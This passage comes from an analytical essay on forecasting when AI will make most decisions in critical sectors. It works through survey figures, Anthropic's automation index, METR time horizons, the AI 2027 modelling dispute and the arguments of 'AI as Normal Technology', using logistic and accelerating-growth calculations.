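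Gartner's wording suggests that even 1% is too high a starting share. In its next sentence, Gartner forecast that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from "less than 1%" in 2024. Since it wrote "less than 1%" for software and "0%" for decisions, it presumably meant a smaller number by "0%". Any share that rounds to 0% is below 0.5%, and a logistic curve starting there crosses 50% before 2030.

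It is hard to believe that AI will make most work decisions by 2029, and Gartner didn't predict that it would. The rise from almost nothing to 15% would happen during the launch of a new kind of product, when the first buyers automate the easiest decisions. The log-odds of a new product's share nearly always rise very fast at first because the starting ratio is tiny. Gartner's two figures don't show that the log-odds would keep rising at that speed once the easy decisions were automated.

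The Bass curve has the advantage that it can start at zero, but it has two constants, a and b, and the 15% can fix only one of them. Many different Bass curves therefore go from 0% in 2024 to exactly 15% in 2028. If organisations never copied each other (b = 0), the curve would reach 50% in 2041. With b ten times as large as a, it would do so in 2033, and with b a hundred times as large, in 2030.

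Gartner's 15% is also a minimum. If agents made 25% of decisions in 2028, the straight line would reach 50% in 2032 instead of 2037.

### IBM's figures: ending close to 50%

The chief executives whom IBM surveyed estimated the share at 25% in 2026 and 48% in 2030. A straight line through those two estimates reaches 50% in spring 2030. Logistic, exponential and Gompertz curves also reach 50% that spring, and all four dates fall within about six weeks of each other.

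The curves agree only because 48% is already close to the threshold. For a 90% share, the straight line gives 2037, the logistic 2038 and the Gompertz 2042.

The 2030 crossing therefore depends heavily on the executives' expectation of 48%. If they had said 38%, the logistic curve would cross in early 2033 and the straight line later that year. Their estimate of the current share matters much less if the 48% is right. With a baseline of 5%, the logistic curve would still cross in early 2030. But the 48% could be wrong too. The executives' two figures imply that the log-odds rise by about 0.25 a year, and at that rate a share starting at 5% would cross in 2037.

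A bigger problem is that both figures cover only codifiable decisions. If those are 40% of the total, as in the earlier illustration, and AI makes none of the others, its share of all decisions is 10% in 2026 and 19.2% in 2030. The log-odds then rise by 0.19 a year, so the logistic curve reaches 50% in the second half of 2037, and the straight line reaches it in 2043.

The 2037 date also depends on the logistic formula's assumption that every decision will eventually be open to AI. Even if AI made every codifiable decision, it would have only 40% of the total. To reach 50%, it would also have to make at least one in six of the remaining decisions, for which nobody could write down the rules. IBM's two figures contain no information about those decisions.

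If companies can delegate only codifiable decisions, AI's share of all decisions is capped at 40% and never reaches half. Even if AI took over codifiable decisions as fast as the chief executives expect, making half of them in 2030 and nine-tenths in 2038, its share of all decisions in 2038 would be 36%. The same two survey answers, extended with the same curve, therefore give 2030, 2037 or never. Which is right depends on how many decisions are codifiable and whether companies will delegate any of the rest, so better software for codifiable decisions would not settle the question.

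### Anthropic's index: six months of data

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes from the company's internal work records, so it doesn't depend on executives' guesses, but it covers a very short period.

If the share of work that Claude "leads" rose from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, its log-odds rose by 3.55 in six months, or 0.59 a month. The ratio of AI-led work to all other work therefore grew by about 80% a month. In August, the log-odds were still 1.05 below the level for a 50% share. At that rate, a logistic curve reaches 50% in a little under two months, in October 2026. A straight line rises about four percentage points a month and reaches 50% in nearly six months, in February 2027.

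The starting date is slightly uncertain. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March. That leaves only five months between the figures, which moves the logistic crossing about nine days earlier and the straight-line crossing about a month earlier.

No published value confirms either date. Pistillo and colleagues consulted Anthropic's page on 17 November 2026, after the logistic curve's projected date, and still gave the August figure as the latest. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a 5 November post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised the company's own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks". If that analysis includes a November value for the index, it could show fairly clearly which projection fits better, because the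 logistic curve predicts about 67% for November and the straight line about 39%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation, offers a partial outside check. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the speed-up came from using AI models as research assistants, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. These findings seem somewhat at odds with AI leading half of the work, but the share could have passed 50% while people stayed in control, because the index counts work that people supervise and approve. Outsiders can't examine the question much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

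More data points would be the best remedy. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that Anthropic charts the level of automation back to August 2025. The simplest test of the substitution model is to convert each monthly share to log-odds and check whether the points lie on a straight line. The months before February would probably contribute little. If the log-odds had already been rising at 0.59 a month, Claude would have led about 0.03% of the work in August 2025, too little for an index of this kind to distinguish from zero. The months between February and August are more useful. If most of the rise came in a single month, perhaps after the company began using a new model, then k was not constant and the October date has no basis.

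The speed also depends on Anthropic's own decisions. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if AI developers coordinated on slowing down. A forecaster who treats 0.59 a month as a property of the technology would miss this possibility.

Applying this rate to organisations that are less eager to delegate would be an even worse mistake. At 0.59 a month, AI's share of decisions in a group of hospitals would rise from 10% to more than 50% in under four months.

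### An 11-year example

In an invented critical sector, AI makes 10% of decisions at the start of 2027. The log-odds of its share rise by a constant 0.20 a year, and the share has no ceiling below 100%. The log-odds start 2.20 below their value at a 50% share, so AI reaches 50% after 2.20 / 0.20 = 11 years, at the end of 2037.

| Start of year | Log-odds | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −2.20 | 10% |
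| 2032 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 2037 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 2038 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 2042 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 2047 | 1.80 | 86% |

The log-odds rise by the same amount every year, but the share gains two points in the first year and about five in the year before the crossing. Someone who extended the first year's gain in a straight line would expect the crossing around 2047, and might conclude around 2037 that AI adoption had unexpectedly accelerated, although k hadn't changed.

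The 0.20 is close to the 0.19 that IBM's figures give if 40% of decisions are codifiable. This is only weak support, since the 40% is an assumption and the survey answers are largely guesses. No one appears to have measured k for any critical sector. The table below shows how many years AI would take to reach 50% at other baselines and speeds.

| AI share today | Log-odds rise 0.10 a year | Log-odds rise 0.20 a year | Log-odds rise 0.40 a year |
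|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38.9 | 19.5 | 9.7 |
| 5% | 29.4 | 14.7 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 22.0 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 25% | 11.0 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

Halving the speed k always doubles the wait, but a baseline of 5% instead of 10% adds less than four years at the middle speed. Even if the baseline is exactly 10%, the crossing date could be anywhere from mid-2032 to the end of 2048 if k could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40. A forecaster with limited time would therefore do better to measure the same kind of decision twice, a few years apart, than to perfect a single estimate of today's share.

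## How the assumed acceleration moves the date

The 11-year example assumed that the log-odds of AI's share rise by 0.20 every year. Many forecasters expect that rate to change, usually because they think AI will improve faster and faster. A fairly small change in the rate can move the crossing date by several years, and a small slowdown can prevent the crossing.

### Adding a term to the formula

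Suppose the speed starts at k and changes by a fixed amount, a, each year. After t years it is k + at, and the average speed up to then is k + at/2. Multiplying the average speed by t gives the total rise in the log-odds. For the invented sector, where AI makes 10% of decisions at the start of 2027 and k is 0.20, the formula becomes

log-odds = −2.197 + 0.20t + at²/2

To find the crossing, the forecaster has to solve kt + at²/2 = G, where G is the starting gap of 2.197. This is a quadratic equation, and its earlier solution is

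wait = 2G / (k + √(k² + 2aG))

When a is zero, the square root equals k and the wait is G/k, or 11.0 years as before.

| Change in speed per year (a) | Speed at the crossing | Wait in years | AI share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 4.9 | Late 2031 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 6.2 | Early 2033 |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 7.9 | Late 2034 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 11.0 | End of 2037 |
| −0.005 | 0.13 | 13.1 | Early 2040 |
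| −0.009 | 0.02 | 19.9 | Late 2046 |
| −0.01 | – | – | Never (peaks near 45%) |

The top row assumes a large acceleration. The ratio of AI decisions to human ones is doubling every three and a half years at the start, and every year by the crossing, less than five years later.

A deceleration moves the date more than an acceleration of the same size. Raising a from zero to 0.005 brings the crossing forward by 1.2 years, while lowering it to −0.005 delays the crossing by 2.2 years. Deceleration delays the crossing, and the speed keeps falling during the delay, which lengthens it further.

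If a is below −k²/(2G), which is about −0.0091 here, the number under the square root is negative and the equation has no solution. The speed then falls to zero before AI's share reaches 50%. If a is exactly at that limit, the share reaches 50% after 22 years, twice the wait at constant speed. Under this formula, any crossing therefore happens within twice the constant-speed wait. A slowdown at the limit reduces the speed each year by less than 5% of its starting value, which a forecaster could easily overlook.

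With a at −0.01, the speed reaches zero in 2047 and AI's share peaks at 45%. After that the formula makes the share fall, which is probably not what the forecaster meant, since a slowdown in delegation doesn't imply that organisations take decisions back. The forecaster can avoid this by making the speed shrink by a constant percentage each year, so that it never reaches zero. If the speed shrinks by 5% a year, the share reaches 50% after about 16 years, but at 10% a year the share levels off at 43%. A slowdown can therefore keep the share below the threshold permanently, even if no law reserves any decisions for people.

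Strong acceleration also makes the baseline less important. Starting from 2% instead of 10% adds 8.5 years to the wait at constant speed, but only 2.9 years when *a* is 0.05. However, a forecaster who assumes strong acceleration has a much greater need to justify it.

### Borrowing the acceleration from AI capability

Estimating an acceleration takes measurements of AI's share of decisions at three or more dates, while estimating a speed takes only two. No critical sector appears to have three such measurements, so forecasters who want an acceleration tend to borrow it from data on what AI can do.

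METR's time horizon is a popular source for these projections. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner than a person would.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the time horizon of 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on when the trend starts. Later estimates are about four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the horizon doubles "roughly every four months". In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

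To see how much the choice matters, suppose a system has a horizon of 3.1 hours and a forecaster wants to know when a system will reach 167 hours, a working month. The horizon has to grow 54-fold, which takes 5.75 doublings.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 3.1 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.1 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.1 years |
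| Later estimates | About 4 months | 8-fold | 1.9 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.4 years |

These are capability dates, so any delay before organisations hand over decisions comes on top.

The doubling times get shorter as the starting year gets later, which suggests acceleration, but part of the change comes from how METR measures the horizon. For the period since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its older set of tasks and 131 days with its newer set. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend became steeper even though the AI systems were the same.

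Estimates of acceleration are especially sensitive to errors of this kind. Anthropic illustrates its trend with three of its models, each about a year apart, that managed tasks of four minutes, an hour and a half, and 12 hours. By these figures, the horizon doubled 4.5 times in the first year and three times in the second, so growth slowed markedly. But METR's January 2026 table gives the middle model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a horizon of 60 minutes. With that figure, the horizon doubled 3.9 times in the first year and 3.6 times in the second, and the slowdown nearly disappears. An error in the middle value affects both years, making growth look faster in one and slower in the other.

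The newest models are also the hardest to measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which is about the limit of what its tasks can measure. METR's periodically updated web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may take some time to measure new models and may skip some entirely. A recent change in speed could therefore be missing from the data.

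Even a real rise in speed doesn't determine how the speed will change afterward. Suppose the speed of delegation in the invented sector rose from 0.10 to 0.20 over the five years before 2027. If the rise continues at the same pace, a is 0.02 and AI's share crosses 50% in late 2034. If the rise was a one-time increase and the speed stays at 0.20, the share crosses 50% at the end of 2037. If the rise was temporary and the speed drops back to 0.10, the share crosses 50% at the end of 2048.

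People disagree about which of these patterns fits the time horizon. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons are growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes both changes to spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. AI companies could increase this spending very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large part, it presumably can't grow much faster than the budgets do.

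Some forecasts based on past trends, however, have been too slow. One group of researchers estimated time horizons for models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they put OpenAI's 2026 model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model could already do nearly all of their tasks, but even the low end of their wider range (eight minutes to an hour) is above the level they had predicted for 2028. This is decent evidence that AI capability can run well ahead of a fitted trend, but a result from one model on one set of tasks doesn't show much about whether the trend itself has become steeper.

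### From software tasks to delegated decisions

To use METR's trend to predict when AI will reach a given share of decisions, a forecaster has to assume some link between the two. The simplest assumption is that the log-odds of AI's share rise by a fixed amount each time the horizon doubles, which makes the wait proportional to the doubling time. If a doubling time of 131 days corresponds to the speed of 0.20 and a wait of 11 years, a doubling time of 89 days gives a wait of 7.5 years, and one of 196 days gives 16.4 years.

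This link leads to strange results over long periods. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would double about 31 times in the 11 years before AI made half the decisions in the sector. Starting from 16 hours, it would grow to more than ten million years of human work. Either the trend will break long before then or capability will stop being the limit on delegation. Either way, a forecaster can't learn much from the trend about the second half of those 11 years.

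Task length is also a poor measure of how hard it is to delegate a decision. If a loan officer needs an hour to assess an application, a horizon of 16 hours is already long enough. Banks that still have people approve loans must have other reasons, which a longer horizon might not change. The horizon is more relevant to work such as planning a hospital's budget, which takes people weeks and involves many connected choices.

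A 50% success rate would be unacceptable for most decisions in critical sectors, and requiring a higher rate shortens the horizon. The AI 2027 forecast, for example, used the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time, and a grid operator might want a rate closer to 99.99%. If reliability improves at a different rate from the 50% horizon, an acceleration taken from the 50% horizon is wrong even as a measure of relevant capability.

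METR's tasks also come from a field where success is fairly easy to check. A program either passes its tests or fails them, while a decision to discharge a patient may look right for weeks and then turn out badly. AI developers can train models much more easily when results are quick and clear, so progress in software could overstate progress in medicine or government.

The main argument for lasting acceleration is that AI helps build better AI. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's latest model as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

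Such a feedback loop could speed up research at AI companies without speeding up delegation elsewhere by the same factor. For example, a company that writes medical software four times as fast doesn't make the regulator review devices any faster. The acceleration would carry over fully only if every step between a new model and a delegated decision sped up too.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

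With a constant doubling time, growth is exponential. Some forecasters assume faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doublings themselves get shorter. In a common version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches 10T, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. The formula has no meaningful value after that point.

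The best-known use of this assumption is in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supporting model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The model forecast when AI would reach this capability, not when it would take over decisions, but forecasters who expect the second to follow soon after the first could use the date as an input.

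In one version of the model, Lifland and fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic put the horizon a superhuman coder needs at a month and a half of human work, while Lifland put it at ten years. The next table applies the two growth assumptions to these requirements and to two much longer ones, counting 167 working hours in a month.

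| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 103 months | 41 months |
| 1 million years | 148 months | 44 months |

If the doubling time stays constant, the disagreement between Jurkovic and Lifland moves the date by more than two years. When each doubling takes less time than the last, it moves the date by less than eight months, and requiring a million years instead of Lifland's ten adds only seven months. These figures leave out other parts of the model, such as the few months the system takes to become cheap and how much AI speeds up AI research.

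In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this kind of curve to historical data on world population. As Zaccone and colleagues recount, the curve reached infinity in 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion, and its growth rate is falling. The curve had fitted the past well, but it required the growth rate to keep rising as the population grew, and the rate stopped doing so.

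Shrinking doubling times make less difference when applied directly to a decision share than when applied to a time horizon. In the invented sector, the ratio of AI decisions to human ones has to grow only ninefold, or 3.2 doublings. If the first doubling takes three and a half years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is 9.8 years, compared with 11.0 if the doubling time stays constant. The effect is much larger if the share starts near zero or the threshold is as high as 99%, because either requires many more doublings.

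### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised the AI 2027 model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), partly because its faster-than-exponential curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had tested this by shortening the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and its median was 2035.

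The forecasters also gave no uncertainty range for the 10% figure, although the date depends heavily on it. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. With 8%, it takes 56 months, and with 15%, it takes 30. The model used 10%, but the AI 2027 team published a graph whose caption gave 15%.

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both accelerate, and both fit the past almost equally well. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a horizon of only a few months. With 11 data points, titotal argued, forecasters shouldn't fit anything more complicated than METR's plain exponential.

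In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the AI 2027 forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data and that they had explained their choice poorly, but they defended faster-than-exponential growth. They had given it a weight of 45% and now thought the weight should have been higher.

Their main argument is that if an AI system can be better than people at tasks of every length, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR defines task length by how long people take, so such a system would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish when the change begins. Lifland guessed, based on his experience of coding, that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones.

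Another argument is that long tasks depend more on general skills, such as making plans and noticing mistakes, while short ones depend more on specialised knowledge. A system that has learned to plan for a year may need to learn little more to plan for two. titotal had doubted an earlier version of this argument because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Neither side had a direct measurement of how much harder it is to progress from one-year to two-year tasks than from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

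The forecasters replied to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is rather than on the date. By their formula, a system starting at 15 nanoseconds would need about 36 progressively faster doublings to reach 15 minutes, which would take roughly 160 years. This answers the objection to the starting point well, but it doesn't make the date any more sensitive to the required horizon. The forecast still depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten.

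The critique also identified a mistake in the code. In the model, AI tools made AI research 1.1 times as fast at the start and, with Lifland's numbers, 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway to that point, the code used a factor of 3.06, but Lifland had intended 1.87. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had guessed that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

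Correcting this error moved Lifland's median date by nine months. All the corrections together, including some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The original date therefore depended heavily on how the model filled in the acceleration between its start and its end, for which there was almost no data.

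A commentator's review, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, argues that much of the dispute is about how closely a model must match the past, and that titotal demands too much in several places. That may be fair for a scenario meant to show what is possible. But failing to reproduce the recent past is a more serious fault in a forecast that people use to plan, because the past is the only part of the curve anyone can check.

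### How the forecasters revised their dates in 2026

By 2026, the AI Futures Project had a new model and a new milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its first-quarter update, the project moved Kokotajlo's median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

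Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. They cited METR's new task set, results for newer models and a closer analysis of the older data. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because one of the new models had impressed him. Part of the move to earlier dates therefore came from this lower requirement rather than from the shorter doubling time.

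The new model still lets each doubling be shorter than the last, now by a median of 8%, but it measures their length in computing power adjusted for better algorithms instead of in months. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions".

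The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. Their simple version assumes that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

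This method reduces uncertainty about the target but adds uncertainty about today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound on that uplift. From that starting point, the gain would need to double 8.9 times, which would take about 44 months. His doubling time also relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who he thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

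The group also made a third forecast, based on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters find this somewhat encouraging, but they chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they could have been subconsciously biased toward confirming what they already believed. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be.

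The AI Futures Project's forecasts are now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments intervening to slow it down. A forecaster who applies this model's acceleration to hospitals or ministries is therefore assuming that regulation doesn't slow AI development, and still has to account for regulation of how those institutions use AI.

The full model uses a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100% to project the share of coding tasks that AI can automate. Unlike an ordinary logistic curve, this one reaches 100% on a definite date, which the forecasters think is more realistic for coding. The same approach could be applied to decision shares, but a forecaster would need a separate argument to use such a ceiling for decisions that the law reserves for people.

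### Testing every assumption: robots and people

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups stress-test influential AI forecasts and publish analyses of how the results change with the assumptions. Zaccone and colleagues do much of this in their own study for the crossing date, the year in which there would be as many humanoid robots as people. The same mathematics applies to AI's share of decisions, although the number of robots implies nothing about who makes decisions.

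The log of the ratio of robots to people rises each year by the difference between their growth rates, and the two populations are equal when it reaches zero. In 2025, with about 10,000 robots and 8.2 billion people, the log is 13.6 below zero, compared with 2.2 below in the invented sector. For robots to equal people in number by 2050, the number of robots would have to grow at a constant 73.5% a year.

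In the baseline, companies build robots in ordinary factories, and growth slows as the number of robots rises. There are one billion robots in 2050 and 3.96 billion in 2100. The United Nations expects 10.19 billion people in 2100, so robots don't catch up with the human population this century.

Zaccone and colleagues then add a hypothetical process, starting in 2050, in which robots help build more robots. This adds 4% a year to the growth in robots, adjusted by a feedback parameter. Each robot becomes more productive as the total rises if the parameter is positive, perhaps because robots can run more of the supply chain, and less productive if it is negative, perhaps because materials run short.

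| Feedback parameter | Extra growth per year at 10 billion robots | Robots equal people |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 2.4% | About 2100 |
| 0 | 4.0% | About 2090 |
| +0.05 | 6.6% | About 2083 |

Nobody has measured the feedback parameter, since robots don't yet build robots on any scale. Varying it over a modest range moves the date by 17 years. As in the invented sector, a slowdown adds more years (ten) than an equal speedup removes (seven). With no feedback, extra growth of 3% a year is just enough for robots to catch up by 2100.

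In a broader test, Zaccone and colleagues drew 4,096 sets of assumptions. They varied the number of robots in 2025 from 1,000 to 100,000 and the number in 2050 from 300 million to two billion. They also varied the year in which robots start building robots, how long a robot lasts, and the feedback parameter. For each set, they calculated how productive robots would have to be for the two populations to be equal by 2100, leaving out any robots that people continued to build. The test therefore produced a range of required productivity levels rather than dates.

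In the median case, each robot would have to contribute 0.178 new robots a year, or about one every five and a half years. The middle 95% of cases ran from 0.095 to 0.340. The requirement depended most on how long robots last, then on the year they start building others and the feedback parameter. The number of robots in 2025 mattered least, though it varied by a factor of 100.

A later start for robots building robots went with a lower requirement, even though it leaves less time before 2100. Under the assumed adoption path, the number of robots is already growing fast, so a later start begins with many more of them. A forecast of decision shares could show the same effect if it assumes that acceleration begins in some future year, because the projected date would also depend on how far AI's share had risen by then.

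Zaccone and colleagues chose the ranges as broad guesses, so the 95% range doesn't mean the true value has a 95% chance of lying within it. Their adoption data are forecasts, based mostly on Morgan Stanley's projections. Their preferred equation fits these forecasts much better than exponential, logistic or Gompertz curves, but a good fit shows only that the equation can reproduce Morgan Stanley's expectations. An accelerating curve fitted to the 48% that IBM's chief executives expect for 2030 would have the same problem.

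## What limits delegation in critical sectors and what pushes it on

In every calculation so far, the forecaster picked the ceiling and the speed. In a real sector, both depend on factors such as how long hospitals test new software, which decisions the law reserves for people, and whether a bank loses customers to rivals that automate faster. A forecaster who identifies these factors can check each one separately.

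### Why delegation could be slow

The best-known case for slow delegation is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and they expect the change to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first reason is that AI systems for safety-critical uses have to be shown to work in the field. They had earlier listed about 50 applications in which machine learning helps make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used modern methods such as the transformers behind today's chatbots. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing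 doesn't reveal. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far companies could expand each round of testing. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the long development to how inefficiently AI learned from data, and argues that this efficiency could improve.

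Proving that an AI system is safe takes time, even if the system learns its task quickly. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars are no worse. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would take six years to cover that distance. A fleet of 10,000 would take about seven months, but a cautious regulator might not allow so many before seeing the evidence. For some decisions, even a huge trial doesn't shorten the wait much. A bank that lets software approve mortgages has to wait years to see who defaults, however many loans the software approves.

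The second reason is that organisations change slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, their use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each one may have to work out for itself how to use AI on complex tasks. Privacy rules can also stop hospitals from pooling what they learn.

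Narayanan and Kapoor's third reason is that people can choose to keep control without approving every decision. They think requiring approval each time removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves decisions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, actions that people can reverse, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automatic tools handle whatever has to happen faster than people can react, while people control the plant as a whole.

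This matters for forecasting the decision share because software could make nearly all of the reactor's decisions by number while people kept effective control. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay therefore argues for a slow rise in AI's share and for lasting human control, but it does not claim that AI will never make most decisions.

Sisodia's synthesis of research on AI in finance offers a better basis for setting a limit on delegation. He proposes that delegation should depend on how serious and reversible a decision is, and on how well someone can check it independently.

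| | Weak independent checks | Strong independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or hard to reverse | People decide; AI finds and prepares information | AI recommends; a person signs off |
| Minor and easy to reverse | People check AI's output before using it | AI acts within fixed limits |

Under Sisodia's scheme, better checking would let AI take over minor decisions, but serious ones would always need a human signature. AI's share of decisions therefore could not exceed the share that are minor. If AI could make only the routine decisions in the earlier hypothetical sector with a million decisions, its share could reach 99% by number but less than 2% by value. The scheme is a recommendation, and firms under pressure may not follow it.

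### The dispute over how fast AI is spreading

The AI Futures Project disagrees most with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI self-improvement, which the group expected to begin within two to ten years and to make AI far more capable. It also argues that they judge adoption by the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine its speed. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed institutions. A doctor can open a chatbot without the meetings, contract and staff training involved when a hospital buys a sepsis tool. Public failures did not necessarily put users off either. After an untested update, the chatbot built into X called itself "MechaHitler". X briefly took it down, but millions of people went on asking it factual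 questions.

Like other adoption figures, these measure consulting AI rather than delegating decisions to it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still chooses the treatment. Informal use might shorten the delay by making doctors comfortable with AI before their hospital considers giving it any authority. It might also lead doctors to defer to AI, but the 76% figure doesn't measure that.

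The most aggressive users also have less effect on when AI makes most decisions than on when it is first deployed. If one hospital lets software discharge patients, AI still won't make most discharge decisions until the hospitals that handle most discharges do the same, so a forecast for health care has to account for cautious hospitals. The AI Futures Project can disregard cautious users because its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces.

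*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong essay, raises a different objection to this reasoning. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. On this view, a slow start is poor evidence that the pace will stay slow.

The two camps disagree less about the next few years than these exchanges suggest. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both camps expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as the industries become convinced that AI is reliable, until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that in 2029 AI might still be unfit for settings that demand very high reliability.

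Their disagreement is mostly about when strong AGI will arrive. The three AI 2027 forecasters who signed the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon, and think building it would itself require slow feedback from the real world. In the model, the forecasters' view implies a sharp rise in speed, perhaps in the 2030s, while Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies a fairly steady speed throughout.

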